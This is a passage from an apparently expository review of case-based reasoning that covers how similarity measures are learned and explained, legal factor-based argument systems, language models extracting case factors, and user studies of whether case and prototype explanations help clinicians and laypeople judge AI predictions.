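A similarity measure that learns from outcomes can't be assumed to capture what experts know, because its training data contain no expert judgements of similarity. In their experiments, Mathisen and colleagues treated every pair of cases as either the same or different. If the classes were full recovery, nearly full recovery and no recovery, a patient who recovered fully would be treated as equally different from one who nearly recovered and one who did not recover at all.

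Outcomes also depend on the treatment. Suppose two patients are alike in every way, but one received a suitable exercise plan and recovered, while the other received an unsuitable one and did not. A network trained only on recovery would learn that these patients are dissimilar. A physiotherapist would say they are almost the same, and that comparing them is a good way to learn which plan to choose. Conversely, the network would treat two patients who both recovered, one through exercise and the other through surgery, as alike even if each patient's treatment would have been unsuitable for the other.

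Basing weights on prediction can also give a high weight to an attribute that may not help anyone choose between treatments. For example, age predicts recovery well if older patients recover more slowly whatever the treatment. If the case base is large enough, a developer can reduce these problems by including the treatment in the analysis, but 105 patients are probably too few.

Outcomes are still worth using, because an expert can be wrong about what makes a case useful. If a physician insists on a boundary at a glucose value of 140, but the outcomes of thousands of past patients show no change there, the developer has good reason to doubt the boundary. A measure learned from those outcomes could then retrieve better cases than the physician's own measure. But it would do so by replacing some of the physician's knowledge, and the physician should be told that.

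A language model's suggestions depend on what people have written down. The two-point threshold on SupportPrim PT's pain scale comes from published research, so a language model could plausibly have suggested it. It is much less likely to supply unrecorded facts, such as that one clinic's patients tend to understate their pain or that a certain machine in a factory jams in damp weather. The invented cooling station is a small example of this, since a factory could reasonably have such a machine but this factory had none.

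Researchers enthusiastic about language models make the same point. Ma, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning*, assume that tacit operational knowledge is hard to get from the text that models learn from, so they have their software agents collect lessons from completed tasks instead. Bergmann, Brand and colleagues (2025), in *EXAR*, a proposed design for systems that combine cases with language models, still list people's tacit expertise as a source that somebody has to elicit explicitly. Neither paper tests how much of this knowledge a model lacks, and the gap may be smaller in fields where practitioners write a lot about their work.

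None of these studies directly compared a measure built by hand, one fitted to outcomes and one configured by a language model with experts' rankings, though such a test would not be very difficult. Several experts could rank past cases for a set of new queries without seeing any system's output. A developer could then use Stahl's retrieval error to compare each measure's rankings with theirs. The developer would also need to check how well the retrieved cases' treatments work, since a measure that matches the experts' rankings could repeat their mistakes.

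For now, a language model may be more useful for questioning experts than for replacing them. Grewenig and colleagues suggest that chatbots could interview experts and help turn their examples into well-formed cases. A model could also draft a complete measure, giving the expert a ranking to criticize on the first day of the project. But the expert may adjust to the draft instead of correcting it. In related work on repeated rounds of expert feedback, McConomy and colleagues found that the expert and the system began to overreact to each other's corrections. By the second round, this had become the most common type of error.

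## Does a similarity score show why a case was chosen?

An expert needs to see how a draft measure ranks cases in order to correct it instead of adjusting to it, and a score alone doesn't show this. A doctor who sees that past patient A scored 0.835 may want to know which attributes produced the score, or why those attributes have their weights. She may also want to know whether A's treatment would suit her current patient, which is probably her reason for using the program.

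All of these are requests for an explanation, but they need different answers. In 2005, Sørmo, Cassens and Aamodt published a list of five explanation goals, which Bach and Mork cite in their work on similarity charts:

- Transparency means explaining how the system reached its answer.
- Justification means explaining why the answer is a good one.
- Relevance means explaining why a question matters, such as why a questionnaire asks about sleep.
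- Conceptualisation means explaining what the system's terms mean, such as what counts as an active day.
- Learning means teaching the user something about the subject.

Showing which attributes produced a score serves transparency, while justification requires showing that A's treatment suits the new patient. Listing the weights also serves transparency, and defending them is part of justification. The weights can also help with relevance, because the answer to a question about an attribute with almost no weight can hardly change the ranking.

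### Breaking a score into contributions

Bach and Mork's charts show which attributes produced a score. Bach and Mork demonstrate the charts on a public dataset of 768 women of Pima heritage, which researchers introduced in 1988 for predicting diabetes. No single measurement clearly separates the women with diabetes from those without it, and the best of eight standard classifiers was about 78% accurate. Many such classifiers can show which attributes matter most overall, but this doesn't explain why one particular woman resembles another.

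Bach and Mork therefore built a weighted sum in myCBR. For each of the three most similar cases, they drew three bar charts with one bar per attribute. The charts show the local similarities, the weights, and the contributions (each weight multiplied by its local similarity).

In their example, the second case scores 0.62 and the third 0.60, so they look almost interchangeable. The charts show that the second case gets its score mostly from glucose, while the third matches less well on glucose and better on BMI. A physician who considers glucose essential could reject the third case, or ask the engineer why a good match on BMI should make up for a worse one on glucose.

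Bach and Mork say the charts help developers understand retrieval. This is plausible, but they report no user study, and the evidence is their own experience working with health researchers.

The three patients from earlier show how such a breakdown works. With weights of 0.5 for glucose, 0.3 for BMI and 0.2 for age, the contributions are as follows:

| | Glucose | BMI | Age | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
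| Patient A | 0.475 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.835 |
| Patient B | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.196 | 0.781 |
| A minus B | +0.175 | −0.105 | −0.016 | +0.054 |

A beats B by 0.054, because A gains 0.175 on glucose and loses 0.105 on BMI and 0.016 on age. In general, the difference between two cases is

$$Sim(q,A) - Sim(q,B) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \cdot \big(sim_i(q,A) - sim_i(q,B)\big)$$

This breakdown is exact because each term depends on only one attribute and the terms add up to the whole difference. The doctor can also work out what would have reversed the order. B needed another 0.054, which required a glucose similarity 0.108 higher, so B would have come first with a reading of 121 instead of 110.

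The table also shows why Bach and Mork need more than one chart. BMI and age each contribute 0.180 to A's score, but A matches poorly on BMI, which has a fairly high weight, and well on age, which has a low weight. Someone who saw only the contributions would miss this difference.

An attribute can also contribute a lot to a case's score but have little effect on the ranking. Age provides more than a fifth of A's score, yet it counts slightly against A in the comparison with B. Year of manufacture in the CBRkit car demonstration is a more extreme example. Its similarity is practically 1 for every car, so it would have one of the longest bars in a chart of any car's score, even though it hardly affects the ranking. To explain why a program chose A, a developer should therefore show the difference between A and the runner-up as well as the contributions to A's score.

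### When the score doesn't split neatly

Other ways of combining local similarities produce scores that are harder to break down by attribute. If the global similarity is the lowest local similarity, A scores 0.60 because of BMI, but BMI alone doesn't account for the whole shortfall of 0.40. A perfect match on BMI would have raised the score only to 0.90, because age would then have been the lowest.

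Suppose instead that a measure multiplies the local similarities for glucose and BMI, and that both are 0.5. The score is 0.25, which is 0.75 below a perfect match. If we start from a perfect match and lower the glucose similarity first, the score falls by 0.5, and lowering the BMI similarity then reduces it by another 0.25. If we lower BMI first, BMI accounts for 0.5 and glucose for 0.25. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages each attribute's share over all possible orders and assigns 0.375 to each. This is reasonable, but it is only a convention for dividing an effect that the two attributes produce together.

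An exact breakdown of a similarity score isn't always informative. The cosine similarity of two embeddings scaled to length 1 is a sum of products, one for each position in the embeddings, so it can be broken down as exactly as a weighted sum. But the fortieth number in an embedding has no medical name, so telling a physician that it contributed 0.03 to the score wouldn't help them understand why the case was chosen.

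### Charts for recipes and sensor readings

To explain a comparison of two workflows or time series, a display also has to show which parts the program paired with each other. In 2023, Schultheis, Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Explanation of Similarities in Process-Oriented Case-Based Reasoning by Visualization*, designed three displays for workflows after a group interview with five people who work in the field:

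- The graph mapping draws the two workflows separately and connects the paired parts with lines. Thicker lines mean higher similarity, and parts of the stored case that have no partner appear in pale grey.
- The merge graph lays one workflow over the other and colours each paired node with the colours of both.
- The heatmap is a set of tables with the similarity of every permitted pair, including those the program didn't use. A developer can therefore see what the alternatives were.

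Their example compares a recipe for cut tomatoes and diced peppers with one for cut cucumbers and shredded onions. The recipes share no ingredients, but their similarity is 0.845. The heatmap helps explain this. Seven of the query's twelve elements are edges, and all seven match perfectly because the two recipes have the same structure. The two cutting steps also match perfectly. Dicing and shredding get 0.5, as do tomato and cucumber, and pepper and onion get 0.14.

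The twelfth element is the node for the recipe as a whole, and the heatmap gives it a similarity of 0, which would make the average over all twelve 0.76. The average is 0.845 only if this node has a similarity of 1, so the illustration seems to contain an error. The error doesn't matter much in a mock-up, but a developer could not find the same error in a real measure from the total alone.

The breakdown also shows a feature of the score that a cook could object to. Two recipes of this shape score at least 8/12, or 0.67, if the edges and the node for the whole recipe all match, even if their steps and ingredients have nothing in common.

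Schultheis and colleagues showed static mock-ups of the three displays to ten researchers who had worked in the field for several years. On a scale from 0 to 4, the graph mapping averaged 3.12 across the requirements, the heatmap 2.76 and the merge graph 2.75. Seven of the ten preferred the graph mapping overall, and the team then built a prototype of it. The team hypothesized that the displays help people understand a measure better and make targeted changes to it, but the participants only rated the designs, so the study didn't test this.

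Other tools deal with cases described by attributes. In SupportPrim, the project behind SupportPrim PT, Marín-Veites and Bach (2022) compared how different sets of weights changed what the system retrieved. According to Grewenig and colleagues, Marín-Veites and Bach also added summaries of the ranking and a detailed view of each query and case, with the local similarities and weighted contributions. *SimViz* is an interactive tool for finding and correcting errors in both data and similarity measures, according to its documentation. Grewenig and colleagues report that it can show how similarities are distributed over a case base. In the car demonstration, such a view should quickly expose the problem with year of manufacture. A version that works with CBRkit is explicitly for developers, not end users.

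For time series, Schander and colleagues draw both recordings on the same axes and connect the points that the program paired. They colour each line by local similarity, and clicking on a line shows the details. Eleven people tried a working prototype on 189 short recordings from a model factory. They gave it an average grade of 1.8 on the German school scale, where 1 is the best.

This is a good grade, but the participants already had experience with similarity measures and with the software. The recordings were also easy to display because they were short. Half of the numerical ones had three entries or fewer, and most of the yes-or-no ones had a single entry. Schander and colleagues acknowledge that they measured perceived suitability, not performance, and that longer recordings could clutter the display. They also found that participants who knew little about a measure still had some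 difficulty understanding it.

Researchers could run a more informative test by planting a mistake in a measure, such as the enormous span for year of manufacture, and asking developers to find it. Half the developers would see the charts and the others only the scores. The researchers could record how many in each group found the mistake and how long they took. A similar test with physicians and technicians would show whether the charts help people who don't build such systems.

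### Tracing a score and justifying it

Schultheis and colleagues require a display to "comprehensibly justify the calculated similarity value", citing the justification goal of Sørmo, Cassens and Aamodt. Schander and colleagues base a similar requirement on the same goal. But in Sørmo, Cassens and Aamodt's list of explanation goals, justification means explaining why an answer is good. A display that shows how a score of 0.845 was calculated serves transparency instead, because a fully traceable score could still be a bad guide to which recipe to reuse.

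If the weights of glucose and BMI in the patient example are swapped, B beats A by 0.086, because B gains 0.175 on BMI and 0.016 on age and loses 0.105 on glucose. This breakdown is as exact and easy to read as the one that put A first, and a breakdown based on random weights would be too. A doctor who compared the two sets of charts would see that they give glucose different weights, but she couldn't tell from the charts which weights are right.

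The charts are still useful for justification, because people can only dispute a weight they know about. A physiotherapist who sees that mental distress decided a ranking can ask why it counts so much. The answer has to come from outside the charts, such as from clinical research or the expert who set the weight.

Developers could keep these answers with the measure by recording who set each weight and local function, when, and why. Grewenig and colleagues note that myCBR's explanations of its concepts can already include the source of the knowledge. For SupportPrim PT, the record could include the research behind the two-point threshold for pain and the team's reason for giving distress a high weight. For the year of manufacture in the car demonstration, it would show that nobody chose the span. Users could then see which parts of the measure to trust least, and maintainers could see what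 to revisit when treatments change.

A recorded reason can support a ranking without supporting the exact weights. If the only recorded reason is that glucose matters more than BMI, either A or B could rank first. But with the weight of age held at 0.2, A ranks first for roughly 94% of the range of glucose weights that fit this reason, so a doctor can see that A's lead hardly depends on the choice of 0.5 for glucose. A program could calculate this percentage and warn the user when a small change in the weights would reverse the order.

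But a record can only contain the grounds that people had. If an expert chose a weight because the resulting rankings looked right, an honest record could give no other reason. An expert pressed for a better reason may only make one up afterwards, as Compton suspected when he developed ripple-down rules. If an algorithm learned the weights from rankings, the record could list the experts and the number of rankings, but other weights might have fitted the same rankings equally well.

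Even if every weight is well justified, A's treatment may not suit the new patient. Suppose A took a drug that is dangerous for people with kidney disease, the new patient has kidney disease, and the system has no attribute for it. No breakdown of the score would reveal the danger. The doctor needs to see A's treatment and its outcome, and to consider differences between the patients that the system's attributes don't cover. If the system also adapts A's treatment, she needs to know what it changed. Grewenig and colleagues distinguish explaining retrieval from explaining adaptation, and suggest displaying the query, the retrieved case and the adapted solution side by side.

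### Arguing from factors instead of a score

Legal case-based reasoning systems have long compared cases differently. A lawyer who wants a court to follow a precedent has to say what the two cases share and answer the other side's objections, and a similarity score of 0.87 would not help with either. Bench-Capon's *HYPO'S Legacy* describes how two influential systems handle this.

HYPO compares trade secret disputes along 13 dimensions, which are aspects of a case that can favour one side or the other, such as how many outsiders the plaintiff told about the secret. Everyday similarity would be a poor guide here. Bench-Capon mentions a line of cases in which courts treated a scaffold, a coffee urn and a bottle of aerated water as relevantly similar to a car, because all were dangerous but didn't look dangerous.

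HYPO ranks one precedent as more "on point" than another only if it shares with the new dispute every dimension that the other shares, and at least one more. In one of Bench-Capon's examples, the precedent Space Aero shares three dimensions with the new dispute and Automated Systems shares two. A program that counted matches would rank Space Aero higher. HYPO ranks neither above the other, because Automated Systems shares at least one dimension with the dispute that Space Aero does not. Choosing between them would require weights for the dimensions, which HYPO doesn't have.

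HYPO then sets out an argument in three steps. For the plaintiff, it cites Space Aero, which the plaintiff won. For the defendant, it points out that the new plaintiff, unlike the one in Space Aero, disclosed secrets to outsiders, and it cites Automated Systems, which the defendant won. For the plaintiff again, it tries to distinguish Automated Systems or to show that the disclosure doesn't defeat the claim, for example by citing a case in which the plaintiff disclosed just as much and still won. The user gets the best arguments for each side and has to decide which side's are stronger.

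CATO, a later system for teaching law students, replaces the dimensions with 26 factors that are simply present or absent. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) notes that there are thirteen for each side. Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, write down which differences count as distinctions. Let $F_1$ be the factors in the current case, $F_2$ those in the precedent, $s(f)$ the side that factor $f$ favours, and $o_2$ the side that won the precedent. Then $f$ is a distinction if

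$$f \in F_2 \setminus F_1 \text{ and } s(f) = o_2, \qquad \text{or} \qquad f \in F_1 \setminus F_2 \text{ and } s(f) \neq o_2$$

So a difference counts against following the precedent only if it makes the current case weaker for the side that won before. If a plaintiff won without evidence of bribery, a new plaintiff who can also prove bribery has an even stronger case, but most similarity measures would lower the score for this difference. They would also raise the score of two disputes because neither involved bribery, while CATO's comparison ignores factors absent from both.

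CATO also helps students judge how much a distinction matters. It groups the factors under more general ones, such as whether the defendant obtained the information by questionable means. Suppose the defendant in the precedent used deception, while the defendant in the new case used invasive techniques but no deception. The defendant can point out this difference, but the plaintiff can downplay it because both cases involve questionable means. If nothing in the new case suggested questionable means, the defendant could emphasise the distinction. Zhang and colleagues consider a distinction significant if one side can emphasise it and the other cannot downplay it.

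This is closer to justification than a breakdown of a score is, because it gives reasons for and against reusing an old decision. *Justification in Case-Based Reasoning* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues) notes that researchers have proposed case-based argumentation as a formal basis for explaining automated decisions more generally. But people still have to supply the knowledge by deciding what the factors are and which side each one favours. In HYPO, the lawyers could argue about how much disclosure is too much, whereas in CATO the analyst who describes the case settles this in advance by marking the factor as present or absent. Bench-Capon adds that when a defendant used deception but also reverse-engineered the product, there may be no general answer to whether the means were questionable.

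A medical system could use arguments of this form and keep its similarity measure. It would use the weighted sum to find patients A and B, then present A's treatment with the arguments for and against it. A's glucose is almost the same as the new patient's, which is a reason to follow A's treatment. A's BMI is eight points higher, which may be a reason not to. B is a possible counterexample if B matches better on BMI and did well on a different treatment. The developers would need medical knowledge about a treatment to decide which differences count against it, and similarity weights don't contain that knowledge. There is some evidence that people would welcome this kind of help, as Gates, Leake and Wilkerson found some benefit in a study with human participants from adding information that supports the comparison of cases.

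### Letting a language model find the factors

Factor-based systems need someone to read every old case and mark its factors. Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, use a language model for this work and a fixed procedure for the argument. In their credit card example, a bank rejected one past applicant who had a limited credit history. It approved another who had a limited credit history and an insufficient income but a long, stable employment history. A new applicant has a limited credit history and a good relationship with the bank.

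The procedure starts from a default decision, say approval, and lets past cases attack it:

1. It sets aside any past case with a factor that the new applicant lacks. This removes the approved applicant, because the new one has neither an insufficient income nor a long employment history.
2. The rejected applicant's case remains. It attacks the default, because it has a different outcome and more specific facts.
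3. A more specific approved case could defend the default by attacking the rejected one, but there isn't one left. The procedure therefore rejects the application.

Anyone can follow this argument, and it involves no weights, but like a fully traceable score, it can rest on a bad rule and lead to an unreasonable decision. Suppose another applicant has a limited credit history and a long employment history. The procedure again sets aside the approved case, because this applicant's income is sufficient, and rejects the application. If the same applicant's income were insufficient, the approved case would apply and the procedure would approve the application. This happens because the procedure doesn't record whether a factor counts for or against approval. Under CATO's approach, a sufficient income could not be a reason to depart from an approval.

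Fungwacharakorn and colleagues tested the system on 50 sets of ten invented past cases, mostly with randomly assigned outcomes. They counted how often it reached the decision that the procedure would reach with correctly marked factors, so the test doesn't measure whether the decisions were sensible. For comparison, they put all the cases into one prompt and asked the model for the outcome, with or without instructions for the argument. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy when the default was rejection and the average share of past cases that should be relevant.

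| Factors in the new case | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant past cases | 6% | 13% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Single prompt, no instructions | 54% | 56% | 46% | 36% | 18% |
| Single prompt, with instructions | 64% | 66% | 52% | 22% | 28% |
| Model extracts factors, procedure decides | 24% | 42% | 74% | 84% | 98% |

Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that a formal procedure becomes more important as cases get richer. This may be right, but the test also gets easier for their system as new cases contain more factors. There were only ten possible factors, so a new case with all ten makes every past case relevant. The model tended to call past cases relevant when they weren't, which caused many errors with six factors and none with ten. Even for relevant cases, it extracted the correct factors only about 80% of the time. The resulting argument may therefore be valid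 but based on facts the model misread.

Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem of misreading by giving the models the factors directly. They tested six models from 2025 on 253 pairs of cases. The models were good at listing distinctions, and in 65% to 92% of the pairs they correctly judged whether a given distinction could be emphasised or downplayed. But they gave the exact set of significant distinctions in only 11% to 34%. This test is strict, since one missing factor makes the whole answer wrong, and today's models are considerably more capable. Still, a short program that applies the definitions gets every answer right, so there is little reason to use a language model for this step.

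Extracting factors also doesn't show how a model uses them. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) points out that a model's output doesn't show how it represents them internally. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested six Claude and GPT models that had to approve or deny requests under written rules. When the similar past cases came without their recorded decisions, all six models approved fewer requests after seeing cases whose facts called for approval than after seeing cases whose facts called for denial. A user who saw the retrieved case and a perfect breakdown of its similarity score would probably have expected the opposite.

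## Do similar cases help people judge an AI's decision?

Convincing people, helping them predict a system and helping them notice its mistakes are separate effects. A retrieved case may look convincing, but it hasn't helped a user predict the model if the user expects the model to follow the case and it does the opposite. If a similar patient's record raises a doctor's trust in a program's right and wrong recommendations equally, she becomes more confident but no better at noticing mistakes.

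Trust also differs from reliance. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a system's influence on what a person does. A doctor may distrust a program and still copy its answer because she is short of time. Whether more reliance is good depends on whether the program is more accurate than she is.

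### Cases against rules

Developers have long assumed that cases explain decisions well, but few have tested this. Gates and Leake, in *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*, surveyed sixteen projects on explaining case-based systems and found that only five had tested their explanations on people. The earliest such test they knew of was by Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey (2003), in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation*. Their 37 participants saw predictions about whether someone leaving a pub was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on details such as the length of the visit and the number of drinks. Each prediction came with a similar past case, a rule or no explanation. The participants judged how convincing it was, and cases scored significantly better than rules.

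This supports the claim that people find cases persuasive, at least on a subject they know something about. Most adults have some idea of how a meal or an extra drink affects blood alcohol, so they can work out for themselves why one drinker's result is relevant to another's. But asking people how convincing a prediction is doesn't show whether they can tell a right prediction from a wrong one.

In *Cases are King*, Gates, Leake and Wilkerson returned to the same subject with 89 participants and a case base of 85 drinkers. Each participant saw twelve predictions, about half of them wrong, without being told which. The explanation was either the most similar case alone, that case with a table or short text comparing it with the new drinker, or that case next to a counterexample, the most similar drinker with the opposite result. Participants rated whether the explanation gave good information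 about the system's decision, whether it was convincing, and whether they would trust the system in future.

The counterexample scored worst. For instance, the table scored somewhere between 0.1 and 0.7 points higher on a five-point scale for good information. Neither the table nor the text scored significantly better than the case alone, so the study detected little benefit from spelling out the similarities.

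The ratings also depended on whether the prediction was wrong. Gates and colleagues think wrong predictions probably got lower ratings, but say they can't be sure. If wrong predictions did get lower ratings, participants noticed that something was wrong, although they never had to accept or reject a prediction.

The low ratings for counterexamples are hard to interpret. Half the predictions were wrong, so counterexamples may have helped by making people more doubtful. The average ratings combine right and wrong predictions, so they don't show whether people doubted the wrong ones more. There is a hint of this in an earlier study by Doyle and colleagues, which Gates and colleagues describe, where counterexamples had little effect overall but were useful when participants thought the recommendation was incorrect.

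### When the nearest case is not the best argument

Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues argue in *Explanation oriented retrieval* that a case between the query and the decision boundary supports a decision more convincingly than the case most similar to the query. The decision boundary is where the prediction changes from one outcome to the other, for example from under the limit to over it.

Suppose a man has drunk 8 units of alcohol and the system predicts that he is over the limit. The case base holds three men who are like him in everything but how much they drank. Each unit of difference lowers the similarity by 0.1. These numbers are invented.

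| | Units | Result | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drinker | 8 | Over (predicted) | |
| Drinker X | 9 | Over | 0.90 |
| Drinker Y | 6 | Over | 0.80 |
| Drinker Z | 5 | Under | 0.70 |

X is the most similar to the new man, but he drank more, so his result doesn't show whether 8 units is enough to put someone over the limit. Y drank less than the new man and was still over the limit, so the new man is probably over it too. This reasoning resembles how CATO treats precedents, where a difference matters only if it weakens the current case.

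The argument fails if another attribute pushes the outcome the other way. If Y had skipped dinner and the new drinker had eaten a large meal, Y's result would prove much less. A program that picks Y therefore needs information about which way each attribute pushes the outcome, which ordinary similarity functions often don't contain. Doyle and colleagues wrote a separate utility function by hand to choose the explanation case. In *KLEOR*, Cummins and Bridge (2006) developed ways to find such cases with less manual work. For example, a program could find the nearest case with the opposite result, here Z, and then look for a case with the predicted result that lies between Z and the new drinker.

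Experts did not always prefer the cases chosen this way. *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System* (Doyle, Walsh and Cunningham, 2006) describes a system built to advise on patients with bronchiolitis, a lung infection in young children. The system showed a past case, text on the features that supported or weakened the comparison, and an estimate of its confidence. According to Gates and Leake, the evaluation included one study with 106 domain experts and another in which 14 experts compared the nearest case with the specially chosen one. Participants favoured the specially chosen cases for bronchiolitis but not for blood alcohol or for a third subject, an online clinic. Doyle and colleagues suspected that this was because bronchiolitis is more complex, so it is less obvious which way each attribute pushes the outcome.

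Showing Y helps to justify the prediction, but if the system copied the result of the nearest case, it used X and not Y. Y then gives a false picture of how the system reached its prediction, unless the display includes a note that Y wasn't used. Outcomes near the boundary are also the hardest to predict, so Y may have been over the limit because of something nobody recorded. Adding Z would let the reader see that the limit seems to fall between 5 and 6 units and that the new man is well past it, which is a good reason to show counterexamples even if people rate them poorly.

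Cunningham and Nugent (2009) note in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* that users may also fail to see why a case chosen for its value as an explanation is relevant.

### Using cases to explain a neural network

An ordinary neural network doesn't look up past cases when it makes a prediction, so it has none to show. Mark Keane and Eoin Kenny proposed pairing the network with a case-based system that uses the same training data, an arrangement they call a twin system. The network makes the prediction, and its twin searches the training data for similar examples to explain it. In *How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks* (2019), they surveyed earlier work of this kind, and *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (2019) counts 21 such pairings.

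The twin needs a similarity measure that reflects how much each feature affects the network's output. Some earlier systems took one set of weights from the network and used it for every query. Others calculated new weights for each query, which makes sense because a feature's effect may differ between patients. Keane and Kenny's method compares cases by their feature contributions. It calculates these by multiplying the activation of each unit in the network's last layer (the number the unit outputs) by the strength of the unit's connection to the predicted class. It then looks for training examples with similar contributions.

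Suppose a network predicts that a new patient "needs surgery", and the three units in its last layer are connected to that class with weights of 2, 0.1 and 0.

| | Activations | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| New patient | 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 | 1.8, 0.02, 0 |
| Patient D | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 1.8, 0.09, 0 |
| Patient E | 0.5, 0.2, 0.8 | 1.0, 0.02, 0 |

If the program compares activations, E is closer to the new patient, at a distance of 0.40 against 0.99 for D. If it compares contributions, D is much closer, at 0.07 against 0.80 for E, because D differs from the new patient only on units that hardly affect this prediction. D therefore better illustrates why the network recommended surgery.

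Twin systems can be good at explaining errors. In one example from *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021), a network reads a handwritten 6 as a 1, and the twin retrieves a training image of a 1 that looks much like the misread digit. In another, a network reads a 6 as a 0, and the twin finds training images that look like sixes but are labeled "0". A developer who saw these images would know to check the labels.

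Anyone can see that the digit is a 6, however, so the user already knows that the network is wrong, whereas a doctor looking at a scan may not. Kenny, Keane and colleagues tested their explanations in user studies in 2021. Gates and colleagues report that there were 184 participants and that the explanations mainly affected how people understood the network's misclassifications. This is valuable, but understanding a known error is easier than noticing an unknown one. A convincing neighbour could also make a mistake look reasonable.

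There is less evidence on whether examples help people predict what a system will do. The closest result that Gates and colleagues mention is from 2023, when Warren and colleagues compared causal explanations with counterfactuals in the blood alcohol task. A counterfactual describes a change that would have reversed the prediction, such as having had two fewer drinks. Counterfactuals improved people's predictions slightly more than causal explanations did. But a counterfactual is usually an invented variation of the query, so the result may not carry over to real past cases. Warren and colleagues also raised the concern that people overestimate how well they understand causes.

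### Networks that compare images with prototypes

In a twin system, the program finds the examples after the network has made its prediction. Prototype networks make the comparison part of the prediction. The best-known design, ProtoPNet, learns a set of prototypes, each of which corresponds to a small part of a training image, such as the head of a particular bird. For a new image, it finds the part that best matches each prototype and adds up the weighted similarities for each class $k$:

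$$score_k = \sum_j w_{kj} \cdot s_j$$

Here $s_j$ is the similarity between prototype $j$ and its best match in the image, and $w_{kj}$ is how much that prototype counts towards class $k$. The score therefore splits exactly into contributions from each prototype, like the weighted sums in conventional case-based reasoning. The network can show the user a prototype next to the part of the image that best matches it, with the message "this looks like that".

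The difficulty is that $s_j$ measures similarity between embeddings, which can differ from the similarity a person sees between the pictures. *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that even JPEG compression artefacts could distort the comparison. Kim and colleagues built HIVE (2022), a framework for testing visual explanations on people. Their participants tended to trust explanations even when the prediction was wrong, and couldn't reliably use them to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

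The problem was still open in 2025, when *This looks like what?*, a review of these networks, raised this question about the similarity score: "Is the color important or the shape?" A user who sees two similar bird heads may assume that the network compared the beaks, but it may have responded to a patch of orange. A language model could add a caption naming the orange and blue feathers, but the review warns that such captions don't necessarily reflect how the network decided.

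To measure the problem, *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) describes scores for how consistent and stable a prototype's meaning is. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) describes a way for users to correct prototypes: they flag those that seem to mix several things, and the program splits them. In a test with artificial birds, one prototype responded both to a red wing with a leg and to a leg alone, and the program split it into one prototype for each.

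A more thorough fix is to decide in advance which attribute each prototype represents. Proto-Caps, a network that predicts whether lung nodules are malignant, learns separate prototypes for attributes that radiologists already use, such as how sharp a nodule's edge is. This meets Goodman's demand to say in which respect two things are similar. *FunnyNodules* (2025) tests Proto-Caps on artificial images, where researchers know the true value of every attribute. Its scores for how well the prototypes match the attributes and predict the diagnosis range from 0.86 to 0.995. Real scans are messier, and people have to label the attributes first, which brings back part of the work of building a similarity measure by hand.

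### What happens when clinicians use them

A prototype may not improve anyone's decisions, even if it means what it seems to mean. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) asked six radiologists to judge 36 lung nodules using Proto-Caps. For a third of the nodules, the radiologists saw only the network's prediction. For another third they also saw attribute scores, and for the rest they saw scores and prototypes. The researchers arranged for the network to be wrong about half of the nodules.

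When the network was right, the radiologists did best with scores and prototypes. When it was wrong, they did worse with scores and prototypes than with the prediction alone, and their confidence in the network tended to rise with the amount of explanation. Scores without prototypes did not lower their accuracy on the nodules the network got wrong. *Proto-Caps*, a later paper on the network, acknowledges that the explanations are persuasive whether the network is right or wrong.

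This looks much more like extra reliance on the AI than better detection of its errors. However, the study included only six radiologists, and they worked from single flat images without the patient's history, which may have made them easier to sway. Proto-Caps is normally right about 93% of the time, so in ordinary use the gains on correct predictions would occur far more often than the losses on incorrect ones.

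Nicolson and colleagues tested a version of ProtoPNet that estimates the age of a foetus from an ultrasound image of the head. Nine sonographers and a doctor training in obstetrics judged 65 images in three stages: first alone, then with the network's estimate, then with both the estimate and prototypes. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate, and to 14.3 when the prototypes were added. The second improvement was not statistically significant, and since the prototypes always came last, practice could also have contributed to it.

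The prototypes made participants slightly more confident but had no significant effect on trust or reliance. To measure reliance, the researchers calculated how far each person moved towards the network's estimate:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{first estimate} - \text{final estimate}}{\text{first estimate} - \text{network's estimate}}$$

Someone who starts at 200 days, sees an estimate of 180 and settles on 187 has moved 13 of the 20 days toward the estimate, which is a weight of advice of 0.65. The average weight of advice was also 0.65 without prototypes, and it was 0.71 with them.

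They also counted how often people relied on the network appropriately, meaning that a person moved towards its estimate when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and didn't when it was further away. This share rose from 66% to 69%, again not significantly. With only ten participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

The effect of the prototypes varied widely between people. Two participants' errors fell by 7.1 days, while two others' rose by more than four days. One of the two who improved most agreed with the network on 49% of images before seeing the prototypes and 98% afterwards. Since the network's average error was only 9.4 days, copying it was a good strategy, and this person may have learned little more than to copy. But the other improved just as much while their agreement rose only from 29% to 37%, so copying can't explain all of the improvement.

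The largest of these experiments is by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. In one part, 623 people without medical training judged whether pictures showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each saw twelve pictures, and the AI was right about ten. Different groups saw the prediction alone or with a heat map of the important regions, similar images, or an explanation written by a language model. The table shows how much their accuracy changed with the AI's help, in percentage points.

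| Display | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

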